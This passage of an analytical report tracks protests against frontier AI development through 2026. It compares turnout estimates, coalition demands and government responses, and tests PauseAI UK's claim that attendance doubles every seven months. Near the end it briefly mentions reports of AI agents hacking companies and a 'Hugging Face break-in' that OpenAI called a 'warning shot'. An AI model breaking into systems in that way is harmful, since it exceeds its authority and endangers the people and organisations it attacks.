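Miller thought 10% was "somewhat optimistic" if development continued. But he believed people would realise how dangerous AI was and stop, so he did not expect extinction. In the meantime he could imagine a swarm of agents taking down power plants or getting into the banking system, and he hoped the world would see hacking "rather than the biological threats".

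He also argued that PauseAI was asking for something easier than climate campaigners do, since nobody would have to stop using energy and companies would just not develop the next generation of AI. Alistair Stewart had made a similar comparison in 2023. The comparison is right about ordinary users, who would keep every model they have now. But a pause would cost a few very rich companies heavily, and they can resist a government far more effectively than scattered households can. People who would have benefited from a later model, such as patients waiting for a new drug, would also lose something.

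Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign "in recent days", a figure that presumably came from the group. Signing up takes a minute, and London's largest PauseAI march that autumn drew about 1,000 people by the highest count. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, at most one in twenty of them marched that day. Some of the others may have lived too far away or written to their MPs instead.

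On the day of the Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, deputy to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, was in Brighton for the annual congress of Britain's trade unions. She said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI and was ready to work with other countries. Without the right guard-rails, she said, there were "clearly huge risks to our national security and society". Foot did not quote her on a pause. The tone at the top of government had changed since 2023, when Rishi Sunak said at Bletchley Park that it was important "not to be alarmist". Haigh's speech and the protest both seem to have been reactions to the same news.

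In Berlin, PauseAI responded to the company leaders' warnings with a rally for slower AI development, one of the first such rallies in Germany. Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old activist, had given up a doctorate in bioinformatics to work on the problem. He told the Walsroder Zeitung that Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" applied to AI because it warns against releasing forces that nobody can control.

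The newspaper promised in its headline to explain why worry about AI brings so few people into the street. Schmidt's own history suggests one explanation, which is that many people who find the warnings plausible presumably still assume, as he once did, that other people will deal with the problem. About a decade earlier, as a computer science student, he thought a superior machine was possible but at least fifty years away. He assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared and he had worked with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules.

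### An emergency in San Francisco

Trazzi called a march in San Francisco for Thursday 17 September, describing it as a rapid response. The plan was to rally at OpenAI at 9 a.m., walk to Anthropic and finish at City Hall before noon. The marchers wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development within San Francisco. Trazzi turned to the city because the federal government had not answered Amodei's and Altman's calls for intervention.

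About two dozen people came, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. It was the last day of Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. The July march had drawn a crowd in the low hundreds, but it was on a Saturday and the organisers had announced it well in advance, while this rally began on a working morning after a few days' notice.

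The city was a clever target in that OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. But the data centres where they train their models are mostly elsewhere, and a city order could hardly stop either company from moving its researchers across the bay. An order that worked would have stopped two labs while Google, Meta and their Chinese competitors carried on, which Trazzi's conditional pause was supposed to avoid. The demand made more sense as a way to get local officials to take a position, though the city does not seem to have declared an emergency.

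Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, also mentioned protests that week at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and in Poland. There seem to be no other reports of either, and Eastman's article is not a careful record, since it dates the San Francisco march to a Friday although local television had covered it on the Thursday. Something probably happened in both places, but the organisers and turnout are unknown.

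In London, a woman from Pull the Plug interrupted a panel called "Why London, Why Now?" from the audience at a design software company's AI event. She said that AI was stealing from people and accused the speakers of pushing local communities into poverty, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*. She also said people were frightened to hear of a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, and were afraid that data centres would leave much of the country in drought. Pull the Plug had started as a campaign about present harms, but one of its activists was now also repeating Hubinger's estimate from days earlier, with the correct deadline.

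### The charge of manufactured panic

Eastman, who writes for the conservative site Legal Insurrection, put "protests" in quotation marks and described the San Francisco marchers as "a small but vocal contingent". The headline mentioned T-shirts and marching robots, apparently to suggest that the protests were staged.

The matching shirts are weak evidence that somebody was paying to manufacture a panic. They show that the protest had organisers, as nearly every protest does, and Trazzi's group had openly advertised the march. PauseAI's protesters wore orange in a San Francisco park in 2023, when hardly anybody was paying attention. Two dozen people on a Thursday morning would also have been a small turnout for a paid campaign.

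The sceptics whom Foot mentioned had a better argument. They suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing ploy or part of the political brinkmanship between the United States and China. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Established labs might welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. And a government that wants to win the AI race has reasons to exaggerate how soon it will be decided.

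Miller thought it "totally understandable" that people suspected "some bizarre marketing stunt". He answered that many of the world's top scientists agreed about the risk, and added, "I wish it was a hoax but I don't think so." His reply is fairly convincing against a hoax. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both signed the extinction statement in 2023, and neither sells a chatbot. The break-in is also hard to explain as publicity, because it exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit from its home state. But sincere scientists can be wrong, so Miller's answer does little to support any particular number for the risk.

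The marketing theory also doesn't help the companies much against the protesters' demands. Someone who thinks the chief executives are bluffing about the danger can ask them to promise a conditional pause and see whether they do.

### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

On Tuesday 20 October activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses, including Los Angeles, New York and places in Florida. The rallies were organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded it to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and bring about federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

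PauseAI grew out of a worry about extinction and then looked for allies. Irreplaceable's founders already knew how to run campaigns and had come to AI later. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named 22 partner organisations, including:

- National Nurses United, the only union on the list
- the Sunrise Movement, Campus Climate Network and Food & Water Watch, which campaign on climate and the environment
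- Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, which organise young people
- Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen

The partners included Stop the AI Race and Evitable, whose founder, David Krueger, had spoken at the spring march. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI were not on the list. Nobody seems to have explained why. PauseAI's leaders may have hesitated because they were wary of general anti-AI feeling, or Irreplaceable may never have asked.

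About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally, and Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke. Dozens walked out at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City. There is no national total. Two dozen people at each of the 50 sites would add up to about 1,200, but a couple of big campuses or many tiny rallies would make that estimate badly wrong.

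Anyone could register a walkout on Irreplaceable's website, so a group of friends on one campus could add a place to the map. PauseAI had spread across seven cities in 2023 in much the same way. A week before the walkout, organisers also sought helpers at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) workshop on AI's effects on labour, democracy and inequality. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) then reported that students across the area planned to join.

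The sign-up form for the MIT workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), gives the clearest definition of a freeze, which is a pause in AI development "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". KQED's report described a similar purpose, giving the public and Congress time to set guardrails.

The freeze would be broader than the pause PauseAI wants, but might be much shorter. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, while the freeze's supporters worded it to cover "AI development" without saying which kind. PauseAI would let training resume when developers can show that the next systems are safe, which may never happen. The freeze would end when there was a plan, which Congress could in principle write within months. The labs could then go back to work even if nobody had solved misalignment.

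It is also easier to ask for because it is a national measure, which Congress could pass without waiting for China or anyone else. But it would leave foreign rivals free to carry on, which PauseAI's treaty is meant to prevent. Stop the AI Race had designed its conditional pause to address the same problem, yet by joining the walkout it supported a demand with no such condition. The group may have reasoned that legislators who began by discussing a freeze could end up with a better-designed measure.

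The words "shared benefits" attracted people who had never responded to the extinction argument. A nurse who expects a hospital to replace her with software has no particular reason to care about misalignment, but she has reason to want a say before the software arrives. A plan for sharing the benefits would also be useful if the extinction warnings proved wrong. The sign about water outside OpenAI, however, could have come from a local data centre protest. Legislators could satisfy the person holding it by changing how data centres are cooled, without affecting frontier training.

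### PauseAI's march on 21 November

Stop AI held marches in several cities on 14 November, but no headcounts are available. A week later, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters in central London to Downing Street.

Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* put the number of marchers in the hundreds, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put it at about 1,000. CiudadCCS, a Caracas newspaper, quoted a marcher who had spoken to international media, so it probably took its figure from another report. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also gave about 1,000 and noted that PauseAI called the march its largest rally to date. The higher figure most likely came from the organisers. Both counts could be roughly right if about 900 people marched, but "hundreds"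 could also describe a much smaller crowd of 400, for example. Either way, the march was probably larger than the one in February, which had about 300 people, and this time PauseAI had no well-known coalition partner to help draw marchers.

Most of the marchers were young, according to CiudadCCS. One placard called AI the stupidest way to die, and another seems to have played on the London Underground's warning to mind the gap. The group still demanded an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced models, followed by binding rules.

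One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC ban is the protesters' best precedent, since governments agreed to phase out a profitable product because scientists warned them about it. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals that did the same job, while nobody can offer the labs a harmless substitute for superintelligence that would earn them as much. Inspectors could also detect CFCs in the air, whereas verifying that nobody is training a forbidden model is an unsolved problem.

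The speakers also asked for stricter British regulation. They had support in Parliament, where the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses, had called for an AI law and an independent regulator. CiudadCCS cited a House of Commons Library paper from October confirming that Britain still had no law specifically on AI. The industry's growth, described in the same article, helps to explain why. A government study that month counted 130,400 AI-related jobs in Britain in 2025, 51% more than the year before, and just over half of the country's AI companies had their registered offices in London. A prime minister who restricted frontier development would risk harming one of the few industries growing that fast, although most of those jobs presumably have little to do with training frontier models.

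Burnham gave a fuller answer on 30 November, nine days after the march reached his street. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

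Burnham's warning was very close to what PauseAI had been telling governments since 2023, but his remedy was milder. The compact doesn't include a pause, and its promise to disclose incidents resembles the openness promises companies made in Seoul, which PauseAI UK later had to press Google to keep. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI bill, so the Joint Committee on Human Rights will probably have to wait for the law it wants. The march may have added a little pressure, but the warnings Burnham had heard from the labs themselves probably mattered more.

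### The second March Against the Machines

On Saturday 5 December protesters again assembled outside the BBC and walked to Downing Street. The march had the same name as February's, March Against the Machines, but different organisers. Mills credited Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug jointly. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) described Pull the Plug as the organiser and Extinction Rebellion as one of more than 30 partner organisations. Pull the Plug's own announcement supports LaPresse's account, since it said Pull the Plug would lead the march.

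The other partners included Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK, the Campaign Against Climate Change and Women in Safe AI. The organisers called it one of the largest demonstrations against AI so far. LaPresse and Mills both put the crowd in the hundreds, which would make it large for this movement but very small for an event with Amnesty as a partner.

Giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the procession. The marchers included the activist Daze Aghaji and Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings court cases. The police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

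Pull the Plug said it was marching because of misinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of data centres, the theft of copyright work and pressure on public services. It argued that women, racialised people and trans people were suffering more than others. Its appeal asked for democratic oversight and regulation but did not mention a pause or extinction. Its sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. It listed no bloc for people who came because of Hubinger's warning, who would have had to tick "other".

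By that standard, the December march belongs only partly to the movement against frontier development, because a government could meet most of the march's demands while the labs kept training larger models. Some marchers clearly wanted more, and one placard read "Stop AI before it stops us". It is unclear whether PauseAI took part. It had marched with Pull the Plug in February, but by the end of the year the two groups were leading separate marches along the same route two weeks apart. They may have disagreed about the message, or each may have become confident enough to hold its own event.

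After the march, Pull the Plug invited people to a "people's assembly" on the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. Unlike in February, the marchers apparently had a citizens' assembly's recommendations to discuss. If the organisers of that assembly chose its members by lot, its recommendations would be better evidence of what the British public wants than the size of any march.

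### Stockholm's first demonstration

While London's marchers were on their way to Downing Street, up to 800 people demonstrated at Medborgarplatsen, a square in central Stockholm, according to Johansson's *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus* (2026). Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) put the turnout at several hundred, citing the news service Omni. An AI writes Techkoll's articles and a human editor checks them, but its figure is consistent with Johansson's.

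PauseAI Sweden organised the demonstration, its first, under the slogan "Control AI – before it's too late!" The group wanted a pause on the most advanced systems until developers can make them safe. Even half of 800 would be a remarkable turnout for a first attempt, given that PauseAI's London protests began with two people. The Swedish group had the advantage of starting after an autumn of frightening news, and it had promised speeches by several well-known AI researchers.

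One of its organisers, Paula Lagos, was 19 and had left school six months earlier. She told Arbetsvärlden (*Paula, 19, ordnar demonstration mot AI*, 2026) that she had joined after watching the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* just after Sweden's election in September. She was working as a substitute teacher because she could not decide what to study when AI might change every profession. She spent several hours a day on the campaign.

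Lagos said that the group did not oppose AI in general or chatbots such as ChatGPT. She feared cyberattacks on water and electricity supplies, and later a system more intelligent than people that might start wars or create deadly viruses. But she talked just as much about work. She said that employers would save money by using AI instead of hiring people, and that wealth would become concentrated among a few people. She thought unions would have to ask what it means to represent workers when there are far fewer jobs, and might need to consider how people without work will survive.

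She was the youngest member of a group made up mostly of middle-aged men who work on AI, and she found that few people her age worried about AI. CiudadCCS had described London's marchers as mostly young, so either the two crowds differed or the groups' organizers are older than the people who attend their protests. The Stockholm crowd of several hundred probably included many people from outside the group's technical core.

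The demonstrators wanted Sweden's new government to do more to control AI. The day before, Göran Hådén of PauseAI Sweden had argued in Syre's *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (2026) that AI was developing faster than society's ability to control it and that the danger called for cooperation between Sweden's rival political blocs. The headline went further and called for a broad government of national unity. Sweden has no leading AI lab, so the most its government could do about frontier training is argue for a treaty, in the EU and elsewhere. An agreement between the blocs would help because treaty negotiations could easily outlast one government.

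## How turnout changed

The largest reported crowd at a protest against frontier AI rose from two people in May 2023 to about 1,000 in November 2026. Most counts in between are rough. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, put San Francisco's July march at "hundreds", which could mean 200 or 900. Reporters and organisers also rarely say whether a figure is peak or total attendance. Of the main events, only London's march in February 2026 has both figures.

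| Date | City | Trigger | Estimate | Who made it | Peak or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 19 May 2023 | London | Conference that weekend | 2 | Miller | Both |
| Tue 23 May 2023 | Brussels | Microsoft event on AI | 5 | Volpicelli | Not stated |
| Fri 29 Sept 2023 | San Francisco | Meta's release of model weights | 25 | Elmore | Not stated |
| Sat 21 Oct 2023 | San Francisco | Bletchley Park summit | 30 to 40 | A participant | Not stated |
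| Mon 12 Feb 2024 | San Francisco | OpenAI's military-use change | "Dozens" | VentureBeat | Not stated |
| Mon 13 May 2024 | London | Seoul summit | About 20 | Gordon | Not stated |
| Mon 13 May 2024 | San Francisco | Seoul summit | About 12 | KQED | Not stated |
| Sun 9 Feb 2025 | London | Paris summit | About 20 | Valentine Jones | Not stated |
| Mon 30 June 2025 | London | Google's late safety report | "A few dozen" (an earlier count gave about 60) | Transformer | Not stated |
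| Sat 13 Dec 2025 | Amsterdam | None specific | About 25 | PauseAI | Not stated |
| Sat 28 Feb 2026 | London | None specific | 300 | Transformer | Peak |
| Sat 28 Feb 2026 | London | None specific | 500 | Pull the Plug | Total |
| Sat 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Anthropic's dropped commitment | "Dozens" | Campbell | Not stated |
| Sat 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Anthropic's dropped commitment | Nearly 200 | Futurism | Not stated |
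| Sat 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | The labs' June statements | "Low hundreds" | Sloan | Not stated |
| Thu 17 Sept 2026 | San Francisco | Warnings from researchers and lab heads | About 24 | Torrez | Not stated |
| Tue 20 Oct 2026 | San Francisco | National walkout | About 24 | KQED | Not stated |
| Sat 21 Nov 2026 | London | The autumn's warnings | About 1,000 | Mills | Not stated |
| Sat 21 Nov 2026 | London | The autumn's warnings | "Hundreds" | Anadolu Ajansı | Not stated |
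| Sat 5 Dec 2026 | London | None specific | "Hundreds" | Mills | Not stated |
| Sat 5 Dec 2026 | Stockholm | None specific | Up to 800 | Johansson | Not stated |

### How much one count can vary

The London march on 28 February 2026 has the most estimates, and the highest is at least ten times the lowest. A reporter for MIT Technology Review watched for a few hours and wrote in *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026) that "a couple hundred" people marched. PauseAI announced "more than 300" the same day, close to Transformer's estimate of the crowd at its peak. Pull the Plug estimated 500 over the whole day. A volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK wrote that she had marched with "thousands".

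All but the last of these estimates could be roughly right. The reporter may have seen only part of the march at once, and Pull the Plug's total includes anyone who came just for the assembly. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, later called the figure of 300 highly uncertain himself. The crowd had become too big for anyone to see all of it from one spot, and people kept arriving and leaving. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer was near the front for at least part of the way, which is a bad place to count from. If she was right, even the whole-day figure was too low by a factor of at least four.

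PauseAI's number has become the usual one anyway. CiudadCCS gave it as plain fact nine months later, without mentioning that anyone had counted differently.

Attendance at San Francisco's marches is just as hard to estimate. In March, Campbell reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, the first stop, while Futurism reported nearly 200. Stop The AI Race's sign-up page lists 189 people who "went", so Futurism's figure may have come from the organisers.

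Sign-up pages tend to overstate attendance. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) lists 96 people who "went" to a conference that about 60 volunteers attended. PauseAI listed 100 people as "going" to the protest the next day, and about 60 seem to have come. If a similar share of sign-ups turned up in San Francisco in March, about 115 people marched.

Estimates for the July march run from 100 to 350 people. Turnout in March was 200, so the crowd may have halved or grown by three-quarters.

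### Testing the seven-month doubling

In the spring of 2026, while appealing for donations, PauseAI UK wrote that attendance at its protests had grown very roughly exponentially since the group began, doubling about every seven months. Anyone can work out a doubling time from two counts:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later count ÷ earlier count)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two counts. Growth from 50 people to 400 is three doublings, so if it took 21 months, the doubling time would be seven months.

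London's November march is a useful test because PauseAI UK published its estimate beforehand. The march took place 8.7 months after the February one. The result depends heavily on which counts go into the formula.

| February | November | What the figures assume | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | February's peak | 5.0 months |
| 500 | 1,000 | February's whole-day total | 8.7 months |
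| 150 | 1,000 | PauseAI's share of February's peak | 3.2 months |
| 300 | 400 | February's peak and a low reading of "hundreds" | 21 months |

If turnout doubled every seven months from 300, about 710 people would attend in November. A crowd of 1,000 would be well above that. It would also exceed the target PauseAI UK set in the spring of a London protest at least twice as large as February's, though the group had hoped to hold that protest within about six months.

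But nobody says whether the 1,000 was a peak or a total. If it was a total, it should be compared with 500, and growth was a little slower than PauseAI UK claimed. Anadolu Ajansı's "hundreds" is consistent with the predicted 710, but also with 400. Growth was probably at least as fast as the group said, but the counts are too imprecise to rule out much slower growth.

The error in a single count can be as large as many months of growth. Excluding the estimate of "thousands", the estimates for February run from about 200 to 500, a gap of 1.3 doublings, or more than nine months of growth at PauseAI UK's rate. The range for San Francisco in July equals more than a year of growth at that rate.

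Two counts can't show that growth is exponential, since a doubling time can be calculated from any increase. Exponential growth means that the crowd multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and London's did not. Reporters estimated it at about 20 people in both May 2024 and February 2025. It then tripled in under five months. "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last," Miller said in PauseAI's press release for the February 2026 march, but that was not true of the February 2025 protest.

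Starting from a protest of two people also makes the growth rate sensitive to small changes in attendance. Between that first protest in 2023 and the latest in February 2026, which drew 300 people, turnout doubled every 4.6 months on average. If three people had attended the first protest, the doubling time would be 5.0 months. PauseAI UK presumably didn't get its seven-month figure by comparing these two protests, because doubling every seven months from two people would have produced a crowd of only about 54 by February 2026.

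Michaël Trazzi, who organised San Francisco's marches, had two objections to the claim. First, turnout had dipped in February 2025, which does not fit a steady curve. Second, PauseAI UK was counting all 300 people in February 2026 as its own, although they were a coalition's crowd. PauseAI UK had written that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were there in equal numbers, so its share was about 150.

Miller accepted most of this. He said that all the counts were rough and that he had not meant anyone to take seven months as a precise figure. He blamed the dip on how little time he had spent organising that protest. He thought 150 was a bit low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many marchers had come for both groups. He said sign-ups for PauseAI alone showed a similar trend. His main point was that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate.

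The first part of that is true of London. The second depends on what "accelerating" means. Using the count of 60 for June 2025, London's crowd grew by about 240 people over the next eight months, and then by about 700 in the 8.7 months to November 2026, if 1,000 is right. Growth sped up in numbers of people but slowed as a proportion, from a fivefold rise to a little over threefold. With Trazzi's count of 150 for February 2026, proportional growth also sped up, from a two-and-a-half-fold rise to more than sixfold.

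PauseAI UK had used this rate to look years ahead. In one of its hopeful scenarios, a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. If turnout doubled every seven months from 300, it would not reach a million until about the end of 2032. Trazzi calculated that it would reach only about 10,000 by February 2029, when, according to a forecast he was using, AI would outperform top human experts. But PauseAI UK was relying on more than doubling, since its scenario includes an AI catastrophe that frightens millions of people before the march.

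Trazzi put the chance of the whole scenario at very roughly 0.5%. He multiplied a 50% chance that the doubling would continue by a 10% chance of a catastrophe of that kind and a 10% chance that the government would respond as hoped. Miller objected that a government would be much more likely to respond after a catastrophe, and he put the chance of a catastrophe closer to 30%. Miller is right that the catastrophe and the response are closely linked, so Trazzi's estimate is probably too low. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the scenario depends mostly on things other than the growth rate.

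PauseAI UK expects exponential growth because it thinks people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI. It pictures these thresholds as a bell curve, with more people passing theirs as AI improves. This is plausible, but it does not imply a fixed doubling time. If evidence builds up at a steady pace, the number of worried people doubles quickly while it is tiny and then takes longer and longer to double. The doubling time would stay constant only if evidence built up faster and faster. Miller may well expect this, since he told Foot that the group's growth had been "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". Even then, the doubling would have to slow once a large part of the public was worried.

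### San Francisco and the October walkout

Turnout in San Francisco fell after July 2026. Somewhere between "dozens" and 200 people protested in March and the low hundreds in July, but only about two dozen came in each of September and October.

The trend in turnout depends almost entirely on the end date chosen. Turnout doubled about every ten months between September 2023, when 25 people protested outside Meta, and March 2026, when nearly 200 took part, but it did not grow between September 2023 and October 2026. Neither comparison is a fair measure of support, because the September 2023 and October 2026 protests were on working days and a different organisation ran the October one.

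The October protest was also part of a walkout spread across 50 cities and campuses, and the few crowds anyone counted were small.

Ranking the protests by largest single crowd would put the walkout near the bottom, which seems to understate its turnout. The rough guess of 1,200 people nationally would exceed the turnout in London in November, but a comparison with PauseAI's international protest day in May 2024 is safer. That day drew at most about 270 people across 14 cities, a total the walkout would have matched with an average of five or six people at each site.

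Irreplaceable recruited through unions, climate groups and student organisations that already had members, and many of those who walked out may never have heard of a conditional pause. Its turnout therefore does not show that PauseAI's kind of protest had grown as much.

### What brought people out

Protests have followed AI summits, company decisions, accidents and researchers' warnings. The largest known summit protest drew 30 to 40 people in San Francisco before the Bletchley Park summit. No count has been published for the protest at Bletchley Park itself, which Campaign for AI Safety (2023) advertised. Decisions by Meta, OpenAI and Google each drew between 25 and about 60 protesters, and Anthropic's dropped commitment drew perhaps 200. Up to 1,000 people protested in London after researchers' warnings in September 2026.

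In these figures, protests prompted by warnings drew the most people, and those prompted by summits drew the fewest. But most of the summit protests took place early in the movement, while the warnings came after it had gained staff and three years of practice. The later protests would therefore have been larger even if people cared equally about every trigger.

Comparing protests that had the same trigger is more informative. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, previewed the September march in San Francisco two days beforehand and noted that Dario Amodei had just endorsed slowing the AI race and that OpenAI was postponing its stock market listing. Although this news was very helpful to the organisers, about two dozen people came, on a Thursday morning. London's march just over nine weeks later drew on the same alarm and had perhaps ten to forty times as many people. It was on a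 Saturday, and its organisers had far longer to recruit. The cities and groups differ too, but the two marches suggest that even very frightening news does not draw a large crowd at two days' notice on a working day.

No weekday protest has a published count above about 60, and every protest of more than 100 people took place on a Saturday. But a Saturday protest by PauseAI in Amsterdam in December 2025 drew only about 25.

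The best-attended weekday protest, at Google DeepMind in June 2025, drew about 60 people. It was held alongside a conference, and PauseAI UK offered accommodation for up to 50 conference attendees. The turnout is therefore weak evidence of how strongly Google's late safety report motivated people who weren't at the conference.

Coalition partners do not reliably add people. The walkout had 22 partners and about two dozen people outside OpenAI. London's last two marches make a better comparison, because both went from the BBC to Downing Street on a Saturday, two weeks apart. For the December march, Pull The Plug had more than 30 partner organisations, offered pay-what-you-can buses and held a placard-making evening with free food and supplies. PauseAI UK's November march had no well-known partner, but its crowd was probably at least as large.

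This is weak evidence that the autumn's warnings about extinction motivated people more than Pull the Plug's list of present harms did, since "hundreds" could describe both crowds and some people presumably didn't want to march twice in a fortnight.

Organising effort may matter more than any of this. Miller says attendance always depends strongly on it, and London's counts started to rise after he began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK in early 2025. By the spring of 2026 the group cost about £100,000 a year to run. About 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. A hundred regulars would have been a third of February's peak crowd. If November's higher count of 1,000 is right, they would have been only a tenth of that march, so it probably drew many people who were new to protesting about AI.

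Accidents are the hardest trigger to judge, because nobody seems to have called a large protest after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. PauseAI UK had imagined what it would do after a "warning shot", the phrase OpenAI later used for the break-in. Its volunteers would protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations for a pause, but the plan assumed there would be 10,000 dedicated volunteers.

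The break-in may have had a delayed effect. Foot attributed September's surge in sign-ups to both the stories about AI agents hacking companies and the warnings of extinction. Miller credited the warnings, and IBTimes UK connected the Downing Street protest with Evan Hubinger's estimate.
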